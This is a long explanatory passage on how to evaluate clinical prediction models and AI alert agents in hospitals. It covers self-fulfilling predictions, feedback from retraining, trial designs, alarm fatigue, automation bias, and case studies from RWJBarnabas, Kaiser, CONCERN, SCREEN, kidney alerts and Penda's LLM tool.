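A model's measured accuracy may even improve when its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that restricts radiotherapy for advanced cancer to patients with slow-growing tumours, because a model predicts that they will live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and that, when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long. Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from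 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model directs a treatment nobody previously received towards high-risk patients, a fall in AUROC means the model did good and a rise means it did harm. Their proof covers a simple case with a single yes-or-no feature, so a hospital can't use it to test its own agent, but it does show that a steady AUROC after launch is weak evidence of success. They also show that if a model's risk estimates match the observed outcomes both before and after launch, using the model has changed nothing.

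These errors can stay hidden for years. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors withdraw life support because of a forecast of poor recovery. Their deaths then match the forecast, whether or not they could have recovered.

### Retraining on altered records

The usual remedy for a model that has become less accurate is to retrain it on recent records. In the example of 100 flagged patients, the recent records show a 20% death rate among people with these warning signs, but 40% would die without the alert. If the hospital sends alerts only when the estimated risk is above 30%, the retrained model triggers no alerts for these patients, and 40 of the 100 die. The next retraining restores the estimate of 40%, and the alerts resume. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback, lists this kind of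 oscillation among the risks.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated repeated retraining with real intensive care records. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period and simulated its deployment in the next. They set each model's warning threshold to catch 90% of deaths. For a chosen share of the correct warnings, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if the staff had saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

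Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Among patients who survived, the share with a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%. Performance roughly levelled off after the first or second retraining, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly predicted would survive, to represent neglect by staff who trusted the model, so the prevented deaths may not account for the whole decline.

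One model's alerts can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney injury model whose alerts prevented some deaths, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. If half of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented a death, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the share of survivors with a false alarm rose from 37% to 46%. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), when two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Treatment prompted by one model changes the patient's condition, so the other model's latest prediction is out of date.

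Vaid and colleagues tried either giving the model a marker for patients whose care had changed because of a prediction or removing those patients from the data. Both repairs helped in some cases, but neither fully restored performance. Removing patients creates a new distortion, because those removed are mostly the ones with the clearest warning signs. Both repairs also need a record of which alerts changed care, and hospitals often lack one. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking patients whose care changes because of a prediction.

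### Only the chosen objects get labels

Astronomers have an easier version of the problem, because observing a supernova does not change it, and they can learn what an object was by taking its spectrum. But they can take spectra of only a small fraction of the objects in Rubin's alerts, and software increasingly helps to choose which. The next classifier is then trained mostly on objects that the current one ranked highly. Bom and colleagues warn that software designed for supernova cosmology will favour supernovae, and that unusual objects may be given low priority unless designers include a separate search for anomalies. An agent that chooses chemistry experiments leaves a similar gap, because nobody learns the results of the experiments it doesn't choose.

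Medicine has a form of selective measurement called "verification bias", which arises when a screening test influences who gets the definitive test, such as a biopsy. If only people with a positive screening result have a biopsy, disease in everyone else is not counted and the screening test appears to miss nobody. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to work from 1983.

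A partial remedy is to measure a small random sample of the rejected cases. Suppose that an agent rejects 100,000 objects in a month, astronomers take spectra of 100 of them at random, and two turn out to be rare explosions. This implies that the agent missed about 2,000, though with only two examples the true number could be anywhere from about 240 to 7,000. The missed explosions found this way can also be used to train the next classifier. However, nearly all the telescope time is spent on ordinary objects.

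### Replay tests and silent trials

Alerts can change outcomes, and this determines what each kind of study can show. A replay test on past records, like ICUGuardian's, gives the weakest evidence that an agent helps patients. It is cheap and safe, can include many rare events, and can compare several agents on the same patients. The agent's alerts reach nobody, so they can't change the outcomes. But the records reflect what doctors suspected at the time and how they treated patients, and the test can't show what staff would have done with an alert.

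The number of correct predictions also doesn't show how many deteriorations the alerts could have prevented, whether predictions are counted hourly or once per patient. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) replayed a hospital deterioration model at a fixed threshold. Judged every hour of every stay, the model made 3,637,960 positive predictions, of which 87,320 (2.4%) were correct. Judged once per patient, four hours after admission, it made 93,997 positive predictions, of which 2,583 (2.7%) were correct. In the hourly count, twelve correct predictions may all concern the same patient, so they represent at most one patient who could be saved.

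A silent trial runs the agent on live data without showing its output to the staff who give care. It can reveal problems that a replay misses, such as late results, broken feeds and a patient population that has changed since the training data. It is also a hospital's last chance to measure precision and recall before alerts start to affect outcomes, so it provides the baseline for later checks. Because staff don't see the alerts, a silent trial can't show whether they help, and neither can a replay.

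### Before-and-after comparisons

Once the alerts are live, the simplest study compares outcomes before and after the launch. This comparison includes the staff's response, but it can't separate the agent's effect from the effects of other changes. Ansari and colleagues point out that deaths might fall because of the season or a new treatment. If deaths don't fall, the agent may still be accurate, because staff may ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer. Hospitals may also buy an agent after an unusually bad year, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing the results with those from similar wards without the agent helps with all of these problems, provided that outcomes in both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

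Alerts can also change who counts as a case. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis a month, and 20 die. Sepsis alerts then lead to more testing, which finds 50 more mild cases. If the same 20 patients die, the death rate among sepsis patients falls from 20% to 13%, even though the alerts saved no lives. The hospital should therefore count deaths among all patients, not only among those with the diagnosis.

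### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

A regression discontinuity study compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. If an agent sends alerts at scores of 60 and above, a patient who scores 60 gets an alert and one who scores 59 does not, although they are about equally ill. A sudden difference in outcomes at 60 is therefore probably due to the alert. The study needs no randomisation, but it measures the alert's effect only at the threshold, not for a patient who scores 90.

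It also uses only a small part of the data. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024) studied alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index on four wards. Of 9,938 patients, 963 entered the main analysis. For patients at the threshold, the alerts lowered the risk of an emergency escalation by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), so the benefit could be very large or close to zero.

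A monitoring agent computes many scores during a patient's stay, and the analyst has to choose one. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score and acknowledged that the alerts might affect later scores. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows how this choice can mislead. Suppose a woman scores 61, just above the alert threshold, and the treatment that follows the alert keeps her next score at 55 when it would otherwise have reached 75. Her highest score is 61, so she is counted as just above the threshold. A patient who scored 59 at first and was also heading for 75 would get no treatment in between and would end up far above the threshold. The group just above the threshold therefore includes some patients who were on course to become much sicker, while the group just below does not, which makes the alert look less useful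 than it is.

In one of Hait's examples, alerts lower the risk by four percentage points, but the analysis shows a rise of one point. The example is extreme, since the alert shifts the next score by half the scale, up in half of the patients and down in the rest. Collecting more data or comparing patients closer to the threshold doesn't remove the error. If alerts shift scores in only one direction, any error comes with a jump in the number of patients at the threshold, which analysts can look for. Shifts in both directions can cancel out, so that no jump appears. Hait does not assess whether this error affected Gallo and colleagues' result.

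Using only the first score avoids the problem. Some patients who start just below the threshold will get an alert later, so the analyst divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in alert rates. If everyone just above the threshold gets an alert, 60% of those just below get one later, and the two groups' outcomes differ by 1.6 percentage points, then the estimated effect of an alert is 1.6 / 0.4, or four percentage points. This calculation assumes that early and late alerts work equally well, which is questionable for a system whose purpose is to send alerts early.

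### Randomised trials

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence, because chance alone decides who gets the alerts. The simplest trials randomise individual patients, but patients on the same ward share nurses. A nurse who hurries to the flagged patients has less time for the others, which harms the comparison group and exaggerates the benefit. The nurse may also learn from the alerts to spot the same signs in other patients, which hides some of the benefit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends randomising whole groups or sites when clinicians compete for the same limited resources. It also proposes a design in which clinicians start and stop receiving an algorithm's help at different, randomly assigned times, since people may respond differently to their hundredth alert than to their first.

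Randomising wards takes many more patients, because patients on one ward tend to have similar outcomes. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of patients per ward and *r* measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per ward and an *r* of only 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many patients. Balcarcel and colleagues add that planning, running and publishing a trial can take several years, by which time the patients and the model may both have changed. An LLM agent raises this problem sharply, since its developer may replace the underlying model long before the trial ends.

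A trial also tests the agent and the staff's response to its alerts together. If it finds no benefit, the alerts may have been wrong, or the nurses may have had no time to act on them. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they record who responded to each alert and what that person did.

### Withholding some alerts at random

A hospital can also build a small trial into everyday use. In a tie-breaker design, the agent always sends alerts for patients with the highest scores, never for those with the lowest, and at random for those in the middle. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the idea to 1969 and presents it as a compromise between learning as much as possible and giving treatment to those who need it most. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) uses the example of an emergency department that sorts patients into five levels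 of urgency and could randomise only those at level three.

A hospital testing a monitoring agent might always send an alert when a patient's score is above 70, never send one when it is below 50, and randomise in between. The randomised patients who get no alert show how often the agent's warnings come true when nobody acts on them, and comparing them with the randomised patients who do get one shows whether alerts help. Their records can also be used for training, since alerts have not altered them. The software should randomise each patient once per stay, because a new draw every 15 minutes would soon give nearly everyone an alert. If a patient's score later rises above 70, the software should send an alert immediately, even if the patient was randomised to receive none.

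Such a trial can be run inside a record system. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that runs silently and randomises patients with a positive antibody test. The study tests whether a risk model shortens the time to diagnosis of autoimmune disease. Autoimmune disease develops slowly, so withholding a prediction is much less dangerous than it would be for a patient who might be bleeding.

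The main ethical objection, raised by Ansari and colleagues, is that once staff rely on an agent, its alerts are part of normal care, and withholding one may put a patient at risk. The standard reply is clinical equipoise. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, a trial meets this requirement if the evidence is uncertain enough that expert practitioners who knew it would disagree about which option is better. They may disagree about alerting staff to a patient with a score of 60, but not to one with a score of 90, whom the design never randomises.

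The rule of setting the threshold by expected harm supports the same reply. At the right threshold, the expected harm of an unnecessary alert equals the expected harm of staying silent, so choosing between them at random does not increase expected harm to patients. The argument weakens as the randomised range gets wider, and it fails if the hospital has set the threshold too high. A narrow range is safer, but the test takes longer to give an answer. If alerts reduced the risk of deterioration in that range from 10% to 8%, the hospital would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

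Equipoise about the alerts' value doesn't rule out harm from withholding them once staff rely on them. A nurse who has used the agent for a year may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well, so a patient whose alert the software withholds could be worse off than if the hospital had never installed the agent. This is a good reason to start randomising on the first day of live use, before staff depend on the alerts and while doubt about their value is greatest.

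## How staff respond to alerts, and what happens to patients

An alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it. The agent sent its message about the woman on the surgical ward at 20:05, and blood was ordered 85 minutes later. Suppose the nurse was changing another patient's dressing, read the message at 20:15, reached the bedside at 20:30 and called the surgeon at 20:40, but the surgeon was operating and didn't call back until 21:15. In that case, detecting the bleeding ten minutes sooner would have saved at most ten minutes, while having a doctor free to take the first call would have saved 35.

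Hospitals differ widely in who receives an alert. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends its most urgent alerts, each with the main reason for it, to the phones of the rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group did this to avoid delays and limit paperwork for bedside nurses and attending doctors. Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California hide the alerts from ward staff and send them to remote nurses, who check the patient's record before calling anyone. CONCERN, a deterioration score that researchers tested in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, appears as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt their work, but nobody in particular has to respond to it.

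How much an alert should interrupt depends on how soon someone has to act. If a score predicts trouble a day ahead, it can be shown as an icon, and it hardly matters if a doctor notices it two hours late. An icon would be useless for the fall alerts at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Georgia, where a bedside sensor recognises movements that people make before they get out of bed. The founder of the sensor's manufacturer estimates that it can detect these movements 30 to 60 seconds before some patients get up, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). The device tells the patient that help is coming and alerts the staff, but a nurse lifting someone two rooms away can't get there in 30 seconds.

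### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) filmed the care of 100 children and recorded 11,745 alarms. Fewer than 1% needed any action. The nurses took a median of about ten minutes to respond and became slower as their shifts went on.

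A slow response can be reasonable. In the earlier example of a hospital with 400 patients, about 12 of every 13 alerts were false, so a nurse who finishes giving out medicines before answering will usually have made the right choice. However, the nurse has no way of knowing which alerts are real.

Bedoya and colleagues found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions with an automated version of the National Early Warning Score. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) notes that the same study also found that clinicians were frustrated by excessive alerts and that bedside nurses largely ignored the score.

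Staff may acknowledge an alert without doing much about it. In SCREEN, a randomised trial of sepsis alerts at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them, and doctors for 72%, according to Critical Care Reviews. But only 14% of these patients had the recommended lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% of patients whose alerts stayed hidden. Some of the others may have already had the test or may not have needed it. Still, a hospital that counts acknowledgements will overestimate how often its alerts change care.

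Hospitals usually limit the burden on staff by sending fewer alerts. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sends no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Kaiser set its threshold high enough to produce one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about 11 a day in a hospital with 400 patients. At that threshold the score detects only 49% of deteriorations, which Kaiser accepted so that its nurses would have time to check the alerts.

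### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system over one's own judgement or other evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI, 76% with suggestions from a good model, and 62% with suggestions from a deliberately flawed model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an image marking the parts of the X-ray that the flawed model had relied on. This should have exposed the mistake, but it raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

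Experience only partly protects staff from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

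Both experiments tested a single decision about a case that someone was already examining. With a monitoring agent, the more likely error is to assume that a patient is well because the agent has not sent an alert. This error is hard to measure because records don't show the visits a nurse decided not to make. Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids after an AI alert, resisted automation bias.

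Fixing one of these problems can worsen the other. Staff learn to doubt an agent that is wrong most of the time, but if it is right 95% of the time, they have little reason to check it and will probably miss the remaining 5% that are errors. Kaiser's arrangement partly guards against both problems, because the remote nurse's main task is to check the alert and ward staff never see a score that could reassure them.

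### The RWJBarnabas study

In July 2026, RWJBarnabas and Rutgers University published the results of their programme, which uses the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), in *NEJM AI*. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, blood tests, nursing assessments and age. Scores below 30 are green, those from 30 to 59 are yellow, and higher scores are red. When a patient's score turns red, the software messages the rapid response team, whose members go to the bedside and decide what to do.

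RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports on a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, all of whom had scores that reached the red range. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it began. After adjustment for differences in the patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

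An 18% reduction in the odds lowers a risk of 23.1% to about 19.8%, which is a 14% reduction in the risk. Before adjustment, the odds fell by 24% and the risk by 4.5 points. Measured differences between the earlier and later patients therefore explain about a quarter of the 4.5-point drop, and there may be other differences that the researchers couldn't measure.

The hospitals changed in other ways too. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the alerts went live across the group in March 2024, while it was still installing Epic's record system, which was due to be finished that October. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* adds that the group had also introduced a sepsis alert and begun to review patient deaths for lessons. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the response teams.

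The extra calls alone probably can't explain the result. Out of every 100 high-risk patients, about 12 more had a call after the programme began. If those 12 had the average risk of death, fewer than three would have died without the call. Yet the adjusted figures imply about three fewer deaths per 100, so the teams would have had to save every one. More likely, the extra calls went to patients at much higher risk than average, teams arrived earlier for patients who would have had a call anyway, or the other changes saved some lives.

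The programme may also have added milder cases to the high-risk group, for example if training led nurses to measure vital signs more often and record more brief abnormalities. RWJBarnabas gave Becker's an early estimate that deaths among all inpatients fell by 15%. This is evidence against that explanation, but the estimate also includes the effects of everything else that changed.

### How a weak score can save lives

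In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the EDI flagged only 54% of deteriorating patients at a threshold of 54, and it would flag fewer at RWJBarnabas's threshold of 60. Deaths could still plausibly have fallen after its introduction, because the number of patients an alert helps depends on how staff respond as well as on recall. If 100 patients deteriorate, a score flags 54 of them and a response team acts on 80% of the alerts, about 43 patients get help. A score that flags 76 helps only about 30 if busy ward staff act on 40% of its alerts.

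RWJBarnabas's alerts also concern very sick people. Before the programme, nearly a quarter of the patients who turned red died, so a team that answers a red alert will often find someone who needs help. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

Accuracy still matters. In the example, giving the response team the better score would get help to about 61 patients. The RWJBarnabas study couldn't detect the loss of help from using a less accurate score, because it included only patients whose scores had turned red. A patient who deteriorated and died with a score of 45 would not appear in either of its death rates.

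### Kaiser's remote nurses

Every hour, Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor programme estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 12 hours. If the risk is 8% or more, a remote nurse reviews the record and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse. That nurse assesses the patient and calls the patient's doctor, who may start a rescue plan, arrange palliative care, or both. The remote nurse then tracks the patient to make sure staff follow the procedure. The rapid response nurses work around the clock and have no regular patients of their own, so they don't have to leave other patients to answer an alert.

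Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar compared 15,487 stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the alert threshold but the hospital had not yet started the programme. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, other patient differences and changes over time, the risk of death was 16% lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar estimates that the programme prevented about 520 deaths a year (range 209 to 831).

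Because the hospitals started at different times, an improvement that reached all of them at once would not be mistaken for an effect of the alerts, as it could be in a simple before-and-after study. Escobar also checked whether patients without an alert were harmed, since they might have received less attention. Their risk of death was 3% lower at hospitals with the programme, a difference that could be due to chance, so there was no sign of harm.

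However, the study could not show how the alerts might have saved lives, because vital-sign checks, treatments and decisions about resuscitation did not differ in any clinically important way between the two groups. Escobar therefore could not rule out that a broad change in the hospitals' culture, rather than the alerts, reduced the deaths. Deaths also fell sharply at RWJBarnabas, again with no clear account of what staff did differently.

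Singh, Laud and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Implementing a Commercial Electronic Early Warning System on Outcomes*, studied an apparently similar arrangement at a 700-bed academic hospital, where critical-care nurses monitored risk scores remotely day and night. Across 53,229 stays, deaths, rapid response calls and cardiac arrest calls did not change significantly. The remote nurses called the bedside nurse, who had other patients, whereas Kaiser's called a response nurse who was free to come. The study also differed from Kaiser's in measuring deaths among all patients, most of whom never had a high score. Kaiser's effect, spread over all its ward patients, was only three deaths per 1,000, which a study of one hospital could easily miss.

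### Is a rapid response call good or bad?

RWJBarnabas treats the rise in rapid response calls as a sign that its programme worked. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the regression discontinuity study by Gallo and colleagues, counted such calls as a bad outcome. It combined them with transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests into one measure of escalation, which fell by 10.4 percentage points. Both programmes used the EDI, but in Gallo and colleagues' hospital the alert prompted the ward's own nurses and doctors to confer. If they solved the problem themselves, the patient no longer needed the response team. The measure would also fall if staff became less willing to call the team for patients who did need it.

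Intensive care transfers are just as hard to interpret, because a transfer can mean that staff acted in time or that they acted too late. Transfers fell at Kaiser, stayed about the same at RWJBarnabas and rose in the CONCERN trial. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of monitoring outside intensive care, found fewer transfers in ten of the 13 studies that measured them. Survival improved in only five of 12 studies and didn't change significantly in the other seven. A hospital therefore can't judge its alerts by transfers without also counting deaths.

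Sending alerts to a response team showed promise before machine-learned scores were common. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital before and after software began sending abnormal vital signs to the team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%). The study was small and had no comparison wards. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar calls more rigorous than the Kaiser study, alerts to a response team shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths or intensive care admissions.

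### Making nurses' worry visible

CONCERN has produced the most striking result of any randomised trial described here. Most scores use vital signs and blood tests, which may change late, whereas CONCERN uses nurses' behaviour. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient checks more often and writes extra notes, sometimes before any measurement is clearly abnormal. The model turns these patterns into an hourly risk level that the whole team can see. A score that copies clinicians' suspicions can look misleadingly accurate in a replay test, but CONCERN is meant to pass one person's suspicion on to colleagues.

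*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not. The analysis included 60,893 stays. Patients whose teams saw the icon had a 35.6% lower risk of death at any given time in their stay (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%) and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, and they went home sooner. Their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* interprets the extra transfers as timely responses to patients who were getting worse.

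The 35.6% is hard to interpret because the analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later counted as a transfer, not a death. Counted this way, there were 181 deaths in the icon group and 265 in the comparison group, which was somewhat smaller. The icon led to more transfers, so some of the apparent reduction may be deaths that happened after a transfer and were not counted. The effect on all hospital deaths could therefore be smaller than 35.6%, but transfers are unlikely to explain the whole difference if they got patients to intensive care in time, as the researchers believe.

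The icon's success is also surprising because staff had to change so little. The CONCERN hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help, whereas RWJBarnabas and Kaiser built elaborate responses around their scores. The icon also appeared only after a patient's first 24 hours. It gave doctors a reason to listen to the nurses already at the bedside.

### Sepsis alerts

The SCREEN trial used a simple rule and no machine learning. The software raised an alert if a patient had two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state) within 12 hours. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in random order, and the analysis included 60,055 admissions.

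| Outcome | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
| Call to the cardiac arrest team | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

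The death rates were almost identical in the two periods, so the benefit appears only after adjustment. There is good reason to adjust, because every ward moved from silent to visible alerts, which put more of the visible period later in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the visible period, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the silent period, and more had weakened immune systems. If sicker patients died at the same rate, the alerts may well have helped. But the size of the benefit depends on how accurately a statistical model can estimate how many patients would have died during the pandemic without the alerts, and Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as only moderate.

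The alerts could plausibly have caused harm too. Patients who triggered visible alerts were about twice as likely to get intravenous fluids within 12 hours (14.4% against 6.8%) and more likely to start new antibiotics (80.8% against 72.2%). Antibiotics can lead to *C. difficile*, a serious bowel infection. But infections with drug-resistant bacteria were slightly less common with visible alerts, so not all of the trial's results fit a pattern of overtreatment.

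The best-known machine-learning alert for sepsis is the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS). Scientific American reports that about 2,000 staff at five Johns Hopkins sites used it in more than 760,000 patient encounters, over 17,000 of which involved sepsis, and that the results suggest earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. The evidence on deaths comes from comparing patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was confirmed later or not at all. Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups. Clinicians may confirm alerts fastest when the sepsis is obvious and easy to treat, in which case some patients in the first group would have done better anyway.

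### Kidney alerts that did not help

Acute kidney injury is easy to detect automatically, because software only has to check for a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. However, trials show that correct alerts about it can fail to help patients. In a trial with more than 6,000 patients at six Yale-affiliated hospitals, the alerts led to a few more tests and better documentation, but patients were just as likely to get worse, need dialysis or die. Physician's Weekly reports that at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without.

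Perry Wilson, who led the trial, could not identify the cause. "Are they giving too much IV fluid? Are they getting distracted?" he asked in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). Chance may have exaggerated the difference, since it concerns only two of the six hospitals. But kidney injury has many causes and no single treatment, so an alert that reports it without suggesting a remedy may lead staff to do something unhelpful.

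*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. The risk of death was 4% lower with alerts (confidence interval from 11% lower to 3% higher), and the researchers judged a benefit as large as 10% unlikely. With alerts, staff consulted kidney specialists 45% more often and gave fewer of the painkillers that can damage kidneys. Dialysis rose from about 59 to 68 patients per 1,000, though the evidence for this increase is of very low quality. The extra dialysis may have been unnecessary, or it may have been help that would otherwise have come too late. Kidney injury was less likely to worsen with alerts, and the reduction in risk was larger (15%) in studies where the alert came with advice about care.

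Study design strongly affected the results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. Three randomised trials found less benefit and possibly some harm. The kidney studies are a reason to expect that randomised trials of the RWJBarnabas and Kaiser programmes would find smaller effects, although both studied a different problem and Kaiser had a stronger design than most.

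### An LLM that checks doctors' work

All of these studies tested conventional scores or fixed rules. The best-known live study of an LLM that checks care unprompted took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, which reads the record as a clinician fills it in and reviews each main step, such as the choice of tests, diagnosis or treatment. A green signal means that it found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge but leaves the decision to them.

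Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an LLM tool that warns of possible errors, at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool worked well only after Penda had coached its clinicians and tracked how they responded. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell from more than a third at first to about a fifth. Getting staff to respond to an LLM's warnings evidently takes the same work as getting them to respond to a deterioration score.

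Fewer errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. When Penda followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. PATH, a global health nonprofit, investigated patient outcomes in a randomised trial of the tool.

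AI Consult has an easier task than an agent on a ward at night, because its warning reaches a clinician who is sitting with the patient and thinking about the same decision. It does not have to find someone, interrupt them or send them to another room. The study therefore provides little evidence about how nurses would respond to an agent like ICUGuardian.

### What nurses report

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes alerts from a nurse's point of view. It opens with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. While Susan is checking a patient in Room 403, a remote "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, tells her to go to Room 412, where someone is at risk of falling. Later she checks AI-written summaries and orders for mistakes and suggests corrections. By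 morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

Susan is a composite character, so her case can't show how common these problems are. But her interruption illustrates a downside of alerts that most studies don't measure. If she reaches Room 412 in time, the hospital records one fewer fall, but it doesn't record that the patient in Room 403 had to wait. The checking is also extra work for someone who didn't choose the software. Wells and Park argue that technical benchmarks are too narrow a test of such tools, because the tools also change what nurses do and who has power over their work. They add that nurses often receive untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors.

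Emory's pilot unit recorded fewer falls and fall injuries with its sensor-based alert system. Emory has since extended the system to five more hospitals, with local nursing leaders helping to refine it. Health Data Management points out that the project could not show how much of the improvement came from the sensor and how much from the new routines around it. To judge whether it could expect similar results, another hospital would also need to know how many nurses the unit had and how often patients fell before the system was introduced.

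RWJBarnabas can reply that its red alerts go to the response team to spare bedside nurses, that front-line staff helped to shape the system, and that clinicians have written guidelines to use the score alongside their own judgement. None of this establishes what happened to the patient in Room 403. Kaiser has the best answer, because it looked for harm among patients without alerts and found none. It also employs response nurses who have no patients of their own, and it spreads the cost of the remote nurses over 21 hospitals. Escobar acknowledges that many other hospitals may not be able to do the same.

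## Agents that act on laboratory instruments

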